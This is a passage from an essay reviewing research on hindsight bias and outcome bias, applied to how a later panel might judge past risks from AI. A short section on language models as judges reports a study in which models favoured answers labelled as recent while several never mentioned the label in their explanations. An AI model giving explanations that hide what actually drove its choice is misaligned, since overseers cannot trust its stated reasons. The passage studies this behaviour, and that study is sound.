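A newer study fits this pattern but cannot confirm it. In two experiments reported in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) had 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students read about four published studies. Some participants did not know the results, some did, and some also received an explanation. Everyone then explained how each study could have come out differently before rating how surprising the real result was and how likely it was to replicate. Knowing the result made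 little difference. Only one of the eight comparisons of likely replication across the two experiments was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that explaining the alternative had removed the bias in all groups. This is plausible, but no group skipped that step, so the experiments cannot show whether it removed the bias. With samples this small, they could also have missed a bias of ordinary size.

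### Rebuilding a forecast from updated knowledge

The RAFT model (Reconstruction After Feedback with Take the Best) gives a more exact account of how memory goes wrong. Its three assumptions are that people who cannot retrieve an earlier choice make it again, that they do this by trying to recall the knowledge the choice was based on, and that the outcome has already updated that knowledge, mainly by filling gaps.

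Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *How knowledge and heuristics affect our reconstruction of the past*, illustrate the process with a colleague, Peter, who bet that Al Gore would win the American presidential election of 2000. After George W. Bush won, Peter remembered having picked Bush. Suppose that Peter had judged the candidates by four cues, starting with the one he trusted most:

| Cue | Gore | Bush, before the result | Bush, after the result |
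|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to maintain prosperity | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Charismatic | no | unknown | yes |
| President seeking re-election | no | no | no |
| From the party in office | yes | no | no |

"Take the Best" is a rule for choosing between two options. A person goes down a list of cues until only one option has a "yes", then picks that option. Before the election, the first three cues did not distinguish between the candidates, so Peter reached the fourth and chose Gore. Bush's victory then suggested that he must have had some charisma, which filled in a missing value for the second cue. When Peter applied the same rule again to recall his choice, he stopped at charisma and wrongly remembered choosing Bush.

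*Hindsight Bias: A By-product of Knowledge Updating* (Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) tested the model in two studies. People's knowledge shifted towards the answer they had learned, and the model accounted for 75% of the cases in which hindsight bias or its reverse occurred. Helping people recall what they had originally known reduced the bias. This is good evidence for choices between two options, but estimating the probability of a complicated event is a different task.

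The model also predicts that people with more complete knowledge will show less bias, presumably because the outcome has fewer gaps to fill. Hertwig and colleagues confirmed this in computer simulations of the model, in which even false knowledge reduced the bias somewhat. They suggest that this effect might explain a dispute over Captain Scott, who died on his way back from the South Pole in 1912. One biographer blamed Scott's poor preparation. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist, compared the expedition's weather records with 17 years of modern data and concluded that his plan would have worked in a normal year. Knowing how rare the cold had been may have kept her from seeing his death as inevitable, though the example is only suggestive.

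The evidence from real experts is less clear. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less hindsight bias among people familiar with a task, with a fairly large correlation of 0.42. Guilbault and colleagues used more studies and a stricter definition of expertise and found no relation, so it would be unwise to rely on a panel's credentials. RAFT suggests the more practical measure of giving the panel the evidence as it stood in the 2020s, including the gaps.

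### Explaining what happened

SARA and RAFT are mainly about memory. In *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*, Blank and Nestler add a third account, causal model theory, to explain judgments of how probable an event was. This theory is the most relevant of the three to a panel, because panel members judge events rather than recall their own forecasts.

On this account, an unexpected outcome makes people look for causes, mainly ones that would have produced it, and they give those causes more weight than anything that pointed the other way. They end up with a neat story in which the outcome follows from what came before, so it seems to have been likely all along. Roese and Vohs trace part of the problem to an asymmetry Dawes described. People looking ahead can appreciate that many causes might lead to many outcomes, but when they look back they fix on one outcome and underrate the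 role of luck.

If building the story takes effort, then distracting people should reduce the bias. Nestler, Blank and von Collani tested this by having people keep a number in mind. Those with a two-digit number showed hindsight bias, but those with an eight-digit number did not. Bernstein and colleagues point out that participants were distracted both when they learned the answer and when they tried to recall their own, so the distraction could have interfered with either step.

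Von der Beck asked whether a story is enough without any known outcome. Days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, she had 432 people estimate the probability of four possible explanations. A year later the aircraft was still missing, and 100 of them took part again. She asked 42 for their current view and 58 to reproduce their original estimates. The table gives the average probabilities for three of the explanations:

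| Explanation | Original estimate of those later asked to reproduce it | Estimate they reproduced a year later | Current view of the other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | 21.0% | 41.3% | 50.2% |
| Hijacked, then crashed | 32.5% | 23.0% | 15.2% |
| Hijacked, then landed | 27.2% | 12.4% | 11.3% |

Opinion had shifted towards a technical failure, and when people tried to recall their original estimates, their answers shifted much of the way too. They also remembered rating a hijacking as less likely than they originally had. Von der Beck found no significant difference between the recalled estimates and current views, and concluded that people believed they had held their present opinion all along. That conclusion goes a little far, because the samples were small and the nine-point gap for technical failure could mean that people still remembered something of their original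 estimates.

She found the same pattern in a laboratory study of a fictional missing ferry, with 94 participants and a delay of about four days. The bias was about as large when people had only a likely explanation as when they were told the true cause, but a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

A panel in 2100 looking back on a catastrophe that never came will know that the world survived, but it may never know for certain why. If its members settle on an explanation, such as that the technology was easy to control, the MH370 study suggests that the explanation alone could distort their view of how things had looked earlier. However, participants in that study initially gave the rejected possibilities around a 30% chance, so it is weak evidence about possibilities that people had given only a few per cent.

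Asking people to explain how events could have ended differently can reduce hindsight bias, but thinking about what might have been can also strengthen it. "She could have won the match" makes a defeat seem less certain, while "She would have won if she had trained harder" offers a satisfying reason for the defeat and can make it seem more inevitable. Panel members would probably do better to describe how a catastrophe could have happened than to name the one decision that prevented it.

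### Surprise and ease

People also use their own surprise as evidence. If an outcome still surprises them, they infer that nobody could have expected it. Pezzo distinguishes the surprise people feel when they first learn of an outcome from any surprise that remains after they try to explain it. Without initial surprise, people have little to explain and show little bias. When people are surprised and then find a good explanation, the bias appears in full. If the surprise persists because no explanation works, the bias shrinks or reverses.

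Calvillo and Gomes found all three patterns with animations of traffic, some of which ended in a crash. Participants first stopped the animation when they were certain a crash was coming. In the hindsight condition, they had already seen the ending and judged when someone new to the animation would stop it. They showed no bias for unsurprising crashes. They thought a newcomer would see moderately surprising crashes coming sooner than they themselves had, and highly surprising ones later.

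The direction of a later panel's error may therefore depend on how its members view their survival. If they can explain it easily, they are likely to underestimate the earlier danger. If it still puzzles them, they might even exaggerate the danger. If they always expected to survive, they may show little bias of this kind. Nobody has tested these predictions on a catastrophe that did not happen, but they give another reason to doubt that the bias is always in the same direction.

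How easily thoughts come to mind can mislead people in a similar way. Sanna and colleagues asked people for thoughts about how the war between the British and the Gurkhas could have ended differently. As Munnich and colleagues describe the results, people who had to produce two thoughts came to see the alternative as more likely, while those who had to produce ten came to see it as less likely. Ten thoughts contain more reasons than two, but the last few are hard to find, and people took the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was far-fetched. In a related experiment, the effect disappeared when people could blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting.

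Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives. All the studies they cite for the contrast between considering two alternatives and ten come from Sanna, Schwarz and their collaborators, so it would be good to see other groups replicate it. Hirt and colleagues offer some separate evidence that ease matters. Asking people to imagine a different team winning a basketball division reduced bias when that team was strong, and so easy to picture as the winner, but only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

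If an organiser, trying to be thorough, asks a panel for ten ways in which AI could have caused a catastrophe, the members might struggle after the fourth and mistake that difficulty for evidence that the risk had been small.

### Written forecasts and judges who do not know

In *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky argues that instructing juries does not help and that people have to write down their predictions in advance. He must be largely right about memory distortion, because a person who can read an old forecast doesn't need to reconstruct it.

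The case for written forecasts is weaker for the other two components. A panel can accept that experts in 2025 said 5% and still think they should have said 1%. A written forecast is more useful if it includes the forecaster's reasons. Roese and Vohs report that people who think more deeply about their original answer recall it better and show less bias, and Hoffrage and colleagues reduced the bias by helping people recall what they had originally known. Neither finding comes from a trial in which a panel judged an old risk with the forecasts available, but both suggest that forecasters should record what they knew and what would have changed their minds.

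The surest way to reduce hindsight bias is not to tell the judge the outcome. Every experiment with a foresight group, which judges without that knowledge, in effect tests this method. A hospital can use it by removing the outcome from a patient's file before a reviewer reads it. A panel judging past risks of human extinction cannot, because its members know from being alive that humanity survived. They could still judge smaller questions whose answers they do not know, such as whether a particular obscure test of an AI system went wrong.

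### A clean judge with a contaminated record

Even a judge with no bias of her own has to rely on what other people have written, often after the event. Wikipedia is useful for studying bias in these sources because it keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers can compare an article's text from before and after an event.

Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, describe a comparison of earlier and later versions of articles that found hindsight bias in articles about disasters but not in articles about any other kind of event, such as elections. The later versions of the disaster articles made the event seem more likely and more foreseeable than the earlier versions did.

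Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view and verifiable sources, but these rules don't necessarily prevent hindsight bias. Von der Beck explains that every sentence in an article can be accurate and properly sourced while the selection of evidence is one-sided, because the author never looked for evidence that pointed elsewhere. She gave 176 people the same eleven invented newspaper reports about a dam in Spain and asked them to write an encyclopedia article, alone or with others. Half also learned that the dam had collapsed. She found that the distortion in the articles was directly related to the writers' own hindsight bias.

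The bias can then pass to readers. In *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures*, 446 people from six countries read an article about the Fukushima nuclear plant, in a version written either before or after the 2011 disaster. They then rated how likely, inevitable and foreseeable the disaster had been. A second study repeated the procedure with 144 people from the United States and Vietnam. Von der Beck concludes that biased articles can increase readers' hindsight bias. The disaster was already famous, so the effect did not depend on readers learning the outcome for the first time. The later version also explained what had caused the disaster, and according to causal model theory, such explanations should increase the bias.

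News coverage may have a similar effect, though this is harder to show. Bryant and Brockway tracked people's views of O. J. Simpson's murder trial, which ended in acquittal. Two days after the verdict, participants' estimates of how likely an acquittal had been showed no distortion. A week later, participants thought it had been significantly more likely. Heavy media coverage could explain the change, but the researchers did not record what participants had read or watched.

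Most of the Wikipedia articles showed no bias, and Oeberst and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia does better than individuals, so the findings should not make a panel distrust every later source. The findings also concern disasters that happened, so they do not test whether histories of a catastrophe that did not happen might have a different fault, such as leaving out warnings that later looked foolish. The safest course is to give the panel documents from the period and withhold later histories until it has made its first estimates.

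### Language models as judges

Organisers of a later panel might ask a language model to read the archives or act as a judge. This would raise some of the same problems, because if a model is trained on text from after an event, that text usually includes the outcome. Telling the model to imagine an earlier date is like Fischhoff's instruction to people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

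*HindsightBench* (2026) tests for this kind of leak. It tells a model that the date is in the past, such as September 2008, gives it a task such as suggesting trades, and checks whether the answers draw on later knowledge. Its developers tested 15 models from seven companies on six measures. Testing a mid-priced commercial model cost about $19 to $30. They also cite earlier work in which the advantage from later knowledge remained after identifying names were removed, so disguising a case may not be enough.

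A model's stated reasons may not reveal the problem either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) had six models choose between answers to the same question and varied the labels attached to the answers. The models tended to choose answers labelled as recent, but on one of the two sets of questions, four of the six never mentioned the label in their explanations. If knowledge of an outcome works in the same way, a panel could not detect its influence from the model's explanation.

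Neither study compared models that were given a case's outcome with models that were not, so neither provides a figure to compare with the human effect size of about 0.35. Fischhoff's first experiment would be easy to adapt to make this comparison. Researchers could invent the cases, so that none appeared in any model's training data, and assign the outcomes at random.

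## Judging past decisions by their results

Outcome bias can make a decision look worse after a bad result, even to someone who correctly estimates the earlier risk. Hindsight bias changes the estimate of the risk itself. To separate the two, Baron and Hershey told people the probabilities and kept them the same whatever the result.

### The same operation with two endings

In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One case was about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in another, placed far from the first in the questionnaire. Students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly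 correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with a reminder to judge the thinking behind it.

The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the unsuccessful version higher in 9%. In the rest, they rated both versions the same, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

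Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count when rating a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still showed outcome bias, as did all four students who said they had ignored the results.

Because medicine is rarely as simple as these cases, a student might suspect that the physician knew something more. The third experiment therefore used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The average difference over four such pairs was 9.9 points.

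Even the outcome of a gamble the man declined affected the ratings. When he took the safe $200 instead, students rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

Baron and Hershey suspected that results affect judgments of a decision partly by directing attention, so that a death on the operating table brings the risk of surgery to mind and a recovery brings the benefits to mind. In their second experiment, 41 students rated both the decisions and the importance of the arguments on each side. When a physician had chosen surgery, students gave more weight to the arguments for it after a success than after a failure. The researchers found no such shift when the patient had made the choice or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, although results still biased the ratings of the decisions in both cases. Attention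 can therefore explain only part of the effect. Some participants in the later medical experiments seem to have regarded luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

### A larger replication

Experiments with 20 to 41 students give only a rough idea of how large the bias is. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 online participants. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure and try to be consistent. These are the average ratings in both studies, on the same scale from −3 to 3:

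| Who decided on surgery | 1988, success | 1988, failure | 2023, success | 2023, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The standardised difference in 2023 was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Even the smaller figure is about twice the 0.35 that seems reasonable for hindsight bias, though ratings of decisions are hard to compare with estimates of probability. Average ratings stayed above zero after a failure, meaning that people approved of the decision less but did not, on average, condemn it.

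Both figures may be somewhat high. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, which drew their attention to the result. The study also used only one medical story. When participants explained their ratings, 29 of those who read about a physician's failure raised ethical concerns, compared with 16 who read about a physician's success, mostly that the patient should have made the choice himself. The difference of 0.77 for the patient's own decision avoids most of this problem, so it is probably the better estimate.

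More surprisingly, participants generally said that results ought to count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the four groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5. In 1988, seven of the eight students who were asked had said that results should not count. The online participants answered just after giving their ratings, so some may have been defending what they had done. Others may have misread "Should you take the outcome into account?" as asking about weighing the possible consequences of surgery, which physicians should do.

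Only 44 people said that results should definitely or probably not count. They still gave the decision an average of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a standardised difference of 0.64. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 0.21 to 1.08. (One sentence in the paper's discussion gets these 44 people the wrong way round and describes them as the ones who thought outcomes important.)

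If most people sincerely think that results should count, they mean something different by a good decision and are not failing by their own standards. Anyone who asks a panel whether a past gamble was reasonable therefore needs to say whether the panel may consider the outcome. The 44 dissenters are some evidence that agreeing on this beforehand would help less than one might hope.

### Whether expertise protects

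Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. The cases covered eight recognised classes of complication. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that was identical except for the severity of the injury. If the real patient had recovered, the patient in the second version suffered permanent harm, and vice versa. The researchers randomly assigned the two versions of each case to separate sets and did not tell the reviewers the study's purpose. Reviewers could rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

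In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. Changing a permanent injury to a temporary one increased it by 28 points.

These are large shifts among people who knew the work well, but they do not isolate outcome bias. The abstract mentions no fixed probabilities, so a permanent injury may also have made the harm seem more predictable. Reviewers could reasonably suspect that a permanent injury resulted from a lapse the summary had left out, since nobody had told them that half the endings were invented. Every patient was harmed, so the study compares only more and less severe harm.

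Doctors don't always judge decisions by their results. In a survey of American physicians about malpractice cases, changing the patient's eventual outcome had little effect on whether the physicians thought the patient should have seen a specialist, while changing how the patient had first presented had a substantial effect.

In *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019) looked at whether outcome bias fades with experience. Their 181 participants ranged from medical students to attending physicians, the most senior group. In six betting questions, a friend turned down a guaranteed $10 to bet on a coin toss. Heads paid $15 in one pair of questions, $20 in another and $35 or $40 in the third, and tails paid nothing. Participants rated each bet on a five-point scale, and the researchers added up how much higher the ratings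 were when the friend won. The total could run from −12 to 12, with zero meaning no bias.

The average outcome bias score for bets was 1.2. Eighty-six people showed outcome bias, 86 scored zero and nine showed the reverse. Students averaged 1.8 and attending physicians 0.6. On three medical cases, scored from −8 to 8, students averaged 1.2 and attending physicians 0.3, but the differences between levels of seniority were just short of statistically significant. People who showed more bias about bets also tended to show more about medicine, with a correlation of 0.38.

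Seniority does seem to go with less bias here, but it is hard to attribute this to experience. Liaw and colleagues conclude that bias decreased with both age and seniority, yet in their regressions it increased with age after controlling for seniority. The age data are also doubtful, because an implausible number of students gave their age as 56 or over. Together, the predictors explained only 8% of the variation in bias about bets and 11% in bias about medicine. The medical cases with good and bad outcomes also involved different patients and operations. A 24-year-old received a pacemaker successfully, while a 42-year-old had major complications after an operation to remove excess skin. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect how wise each operation was.

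The researchers suggest that senior doctors may have learned to discount results, or may just be more confident and so less likely to revise a first opinion. Only the first would be much use to a panel, because a confident judge who ignores the result may also ignore good reasons to change her mind.

Liaw and colleagues describe research by Sacchi and Cherubini in which results affected even doctors' opinions of their own diagnostic decisions. Results also affected peer reviewers in an experiment by Emerson and others, which Aiyer and colleagues describe. The reviewers received manuscripts that were identical except for the results, and they recommended publication more often when the results were positive.

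### Jurors and judges

In a negligence case, jurors are supposed to judge whether the defendant behaved reasonably at the time, regardless of what happened next. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* warns that jurors who know about an accident will find this very difficult.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with a scenario in which a city had to decide whether to take precautions against a river flood. One group of participants considered the evidence as if at an administrative hearing, before any flood. Two other groups considered parallel evidence as if at a trial, after a flood had damaged someone's property. One of the trial groups also received instructions intended to counteract hindsight.

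The precaution was to pay for staff over the coming winter. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the people at the hearing thought the city should take it, while 56.9% of those in the trial groups thought the city should have taken it. Knowing about the flood therefore multiplied the odds of a verdict in favour of the precaution by about four. The special instructions made no significant difference.

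This result is closer to real life than a rating of a roulette bet, but it mixes outcome bias with hindsight bias. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* reports that people judging in hindsight also thought the flood had been more probable. That higher estimate could explain some or all of the harsher verdicts. People at the trial also had an injured owner in front of them, while people at the hearing did not, so sympathy might have moved some verdicts even if nobody's view of the risk had changed.

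Legal training may limit the effect of knowing a result, but it does not remove it. In a 2001 study, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges an account of a lawsuit, told each of them one of three possible results of the appeal, and asked which result had been most likely. The judges tended to choose the one they had been told. In a later study of about 900 judges, the same researchers asked whether police had had sufficient grounds for a search. The rulings were much the same whether or not the judges knew that the search had turned up evidence. Detailed rules govern these decisions, which may leave less room for the result to influence them. A judge deciding whether someone took an acceptable risk with a new technology would have far fewer rules to rely on. Neither study held the probabilities fixed, so they are better evidence about hindsight in general than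 about outcome bias.

### Coaches after narrow losses

Professional coaches have more at stake than participants in an experiment, and they make the same kind of decision many times a season. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, the economists Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) first studied American football. They found that coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. In the version published in 2015, they studied professional basketball instead.

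Their method relies on very close games. A team that loses by 20 points probably has a real weakness, and its coach has good reason to change something. But a one-point loss gives a coach almost no more information than a one-point win. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reports that teams that narrowly won and teams that narrowly lost had won nearly the same share of their previous five games, and went on to win nearly the same share of their next five. If coaches responded only to how well their teams had played, they should change the starting line-up about equally often after a narrow win and a narrow loss.

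In data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, an account from the economists' university, reports that coaches changed the line-up after about a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins. That gap is larger than 17%, perhaps because it covers a wider range of close games, while the 17% figure compares games right at the line between winning and losing.

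Free throws provide a second test. A coach has almost no control over how accurately the other team shoots them, but he is about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters for the next game if the opponents make 80% instead of 70%. The effect is tiny, but there should be none. Price and his colleagues also checked whether betting markets predicted which team would be luckier with free throws, and found almost no sign that they did.

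*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* reports that basketball coaches reacted to losses even when the loss was expected. It estimates that hasty changes led to about one extra defeat per team each season. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the basketball result and found the same pattern in the top women's league, college basketball and professional football, though it had weakened over time in some cases.

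The coaches' motives are less certain than their behaviour. A coach may know that a one-point loss means little and still change the line-up because the owner and the fans expect him to do something. The outcome bias would then be partly that of the people who might fire him. Results would still be influencing judgments that they should not, but the line-up changes would not show that experienced coaches misjudge their own strategies.

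### When a result is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result is often sensible. Outsiders seldom know everything the decision maker knew, and a bad result may be a clue to what they are missing. Baron and Hershey accept that if we know only that a space shuttle has crashed, it is reasonable to start by assuming that someone decided badly. Results can also reveal the odds in similar cases, as the draws from Fischhoff and Beyth's urn did.

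*Hindsight Evidence* argues that a result may be evidence both of how probable an accident was and of how well someone decided. According to the paper, courts occasionally acknowledge that such evidence is relevant, but they treat it inconsistently across several areas of law.

A simple calculation shows how strong this defence is. Suppose that half of all surgeons choose their patients carefully and 5% of those patients die, while the other half choose carelessly and 15% die. If we know only the outcome for one patient, a death raises the probability that the surgeon is careless from 50% to 75%, while a survival lowers it only to about 47%. As with the hidden heart defect, a death is much stronger evidence about the surgeon's care in choosing patients than a survival is.

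The imbalance grows as disasters become rarer. If careful people run a 1% risk of disaster and careless people a 3% risk, a disaster again raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 75%, while the absence of one lowers it only to about 49.5%. The defence can therefore justify a good deal of blame after a rare disaster, but very little praise when none happens.

The defence also requires that results tell people something new about the decision. The results of the roulette gambles don't, because everyone knows the odds and skill plays no part. If results influenced ratings only because people were making sensible guesses about hidden information, the effect should have vanished for these gambles. Instead, it was about twice as large as the effect for physicians' decisions to operate, measured on the same 60-point scale, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different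 participants and cases.

In their fourth experiment, on medical skill, Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician who made the decision never carried out the operation, had no influence over who did, and knew nothing relevant that the students did not. They also left out the ratings of anyone who thought results should count. Good results still raised the average rating of the decision by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale, and predictions of the physician's future competence by 3.4 points on a scale where 100 meant the most competent in the country. Both effects are small but statistically significant.

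The fifth experiment went further by reversing the sensible inference. A class of 111 students imagined that a classmate would choose between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each and a black card nothing. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black ones, and the other had an unknown mixture. The classmate drew from one deck and then switched to the other, and either won both times or lost both times.

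If the classmate's first card came from the mystery deck and was red, the deck probably held plenty of red, so switching decks was a mistake. If the card was black, switching was sensible. The classmate who lost had therefore made the better decision. Before and after learning what had happened, students said how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, to let the classmate make two more choices for them.

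| First deck and result | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Students who changed their answer mostly moved towards the winner and away from the loser, even when the loser had made the better choice. But 67 of the 111 did not change their answer. Many explained that everything had been luck.

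Other studies with money found similar effects. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by König-Kersting and others in which investment results affected people's trust in financial agents, although chance alone had decided those results. The basketball studies also rule out most of the defence, because a one-point margin and an opponent's free throws are such weak evidence about the coach.

Several of the more realistic studies do not rule out the possibility that participants learned something relevant from the outcome. The anaesthesiologists could have drawn inferences from the injury, and the mock jurors from the flood. Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that they never told participants the coin was fair, so a win might have suggested that the friend had found a coin that favoured heads. The heart-surgery replication only partly rules out such inferences, because it gave everyone the 8% figure but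 did not say that the physician knew nothing else about the patient.

Participants can also disbelieve what they read. Baron and Hershey concede that someone told exactly what a physician knew may still suspect that the physician knew more, but they would call this a bias if the person had no good reason for the suspicion. The studies of gambles, cards and close games are good evidence that results influence people more than they should. They do not show how much of the larger shifts in judgments about medicine and law comes from bias and how much from reasonable inference.

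### From a good result to a small danger

A panel can estimate a past risk without judging anyone's decisions. Outcome bias could still affect its estimate if members inferred from a good outcome that the gamble was acceptable, and then inferred from its acceptability that the danger was small. If people make only the first inference, outcome bias will distort a panel's verdict on the engineers and regulators of the 2020s but not its estimate of the risk.

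Plenty of evidence supports the first step, but most of it compares good results with bad ones. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original experiment included a group that rated the decision without knowing the result. The gap between success and failure could therefore come mostly from harsher ratings after a failure. The card experiment gives some reason to think that good results matter too, because it measured students' willingness to trust the classmate beforehand. After two wins, 18 students became more willing and one became less willing. The comparison is imperfect because the students also learned which decks the classmate had chosen, but that alone gave them little reason to be impressed.

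The second step is a poor inference because a dangerous gamble can still be acceptable if the possible benefit is large enough. The heart patient who accepted an 8% chance of death may well have chosen wisely, but the operation was dangerous even though he survived.

If sensible people took a risk, they presumably had grounds for thinking it small, because sensible people do not usually run large risks without a strong reason. But anyone who argues this way needs independent evidence that the people were sensible. If the only evidence is that nothing went wrong, the argument is circular, because it uses the good result to show that their judgment was sound and then uses their judgment to show that a bad result was unlikely.

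None of the experiments with fixed probabilities tests the second step. Baron and Hershey stated the risks so that beliefs about danger could not affect the ratings, and Aiyer and colleagues did the same. Neither study asked people afterwards how dangerous the decision had seemed. An older study that Baron and Hershey discuss, by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), comes closer. Nurses read about poor nursing, such as leaving a bed rail down, which either led to a fall or did no harm. The result affected both how probable they thought the harm had been and how responsible they held the nurse in the story. But among nurses who had read about the same result, the two judgments were not significantly correlated.

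That counts slightly against the second step. If people excused a decision because they thought the danger was small, or thought it was small because they excused the decision, their judgments of the two should correlate. But the evidence is weak, because responsibility is not the same as the quality of a decision, and the study may have been too small to detect a correlation.

People may also infer how dangerous a situation was directly from the result, without judging the decision. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants judged harm to have been less probable after a neutral result than after a harmful one, which is hindsight bias. The comparison does not show whether the neutral result lowered their estimates or the harmful one raised them.

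To test the second step directly, researchers would have to change the verdict without changing the result. They could describe a risky decision without giving the odds or the result, then tell some participants that an independent review had found the decision acceptable and others that it had found it reckless. To keep participants from treating the review as evidence about the odds, researchers would have to make clear that the reviewers were no more expert than the participants and had read only the same description. If participants told of the approval still estimated the danger as lower than the others did, the second step would have some support.

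## Disasters that did not happen

Most well-known experiments on hindsight bias are about events that happened, such as a British victory, a patient's death or a river flood. If the outcome was a disaster, the bias raises estimates of the earlier risk. The same bias should lower people's estimates of the risk when they know that the disaster did not happen.

Hindsight bias may be weaker when a disaster does not happen. "No disaster" is less specific than the four endings that Fischhoff gave his students, because it covers every possible outcome except one, and often nobody notices it. On causal model theory, hindsight bias starts with surprise, and few people are surprised when no war begins overnight. The evidence so far supports this view. In the Nixon study, Fischhoff and Beyth found no reliable hindsight bias for non-events, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a smaller effect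 when people learned that something had not happened.

Some feared disasters come with a date, however, and then everyone notices when nothing happens.

### The year-2000 computer failures

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, engineers and governments warned that banks, power stations and transport systems might fail on 1 January 2000, but very little went wrong.

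Pease and colleagues (2003), in *Memory Distortions for Pre-Y2K Expectancies*, asked people before the year 2000 what trouble they expected and later asked them to recall their answers. People remembered expecting less trouble than they had predicted. The theory predicts this reversal, and the study found it for a real danger that much of the world had worried about.

This is still only a short study of one event, and forgetting may explain some of the result. As with the Nixon forecasts, people who half-remember a figure tend to recall one closer to the middle of the scale. Many people expected at least some computer trouble in 2000, so their remembered forecasts had plenty of room to fall. There would be much less room if someone had given a catastrophe a 3% chance. The study also tests only people's memory of their own forecasts, which matters little to someone who later judges other people's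 forecasts.

Another study of real events suggests that feelings about an outcome affect hindsight bias. Pezzo and Beckstead, in *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, asked 153 students to estimate how likely 30 events in their own lives were to occur in the next two months, and later to recall their estimates. Among events that did occur, the bias was smaller for bad ones. The absence of a feared disaster is good news, so people may have less reason to resist thinking they had expected that outcome. But the study covered personal events, and its findings may not apply to a worldwide computer failure.

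It can be reasonable to lower one's estimate of the year-2000 danger because the date passed quietly, since that outcome is evidence about the risk. The strength of the evidence depends on why so little went wrong. Governments and companies had spent years repairing their systems, at a cost usually put in the hundreds of billions of dollars. On one view, the danger was real and this work averted it. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued instead that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries, schools and small businesses that had done little also had few serious problems.

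An example with invented figures shows why the unrepaired systems matter so much in this dispute. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the fault was dangerous and a 50% chance that it was harmless. If it was dangerous, the chance of serious failures was 50% in a country that repaired nothing and 2% in a country that repaired its systems. A quiet New Year then lowers the probability that the fault was dangerous from 50% to 33% if it is observed in the unrepaired country, but only to 49.5% if it is observed in the repaired one.

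The countries' results were not independent, because software companies supplied the same corrected programs to customers everywhere, including those who had made no special effort. If the results had been independent, five countries that had little trouble despite not repairing their systems would lower the probability to about 3%. Some of the less prepared countries also relied less on computers. Quiggin's comparison is the right kind of evidence, but for these reasons it is weaker than a count of countries would suggest.

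Someone who says in hindsight that "the risk was small" may mean the risk before the repairs or the risk that remained after them. In the example, a person who believes the fault was dangerous can truthfully say that a repaired country faced a 2% risk on the last day of 1999. It would be a serious error to conclude that the risk would have been only 2% without the repairs. People can make this error without hindsight bias, and it always makes successful prevention look less necessary than it was.

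### "The system held" and "it almost happened"

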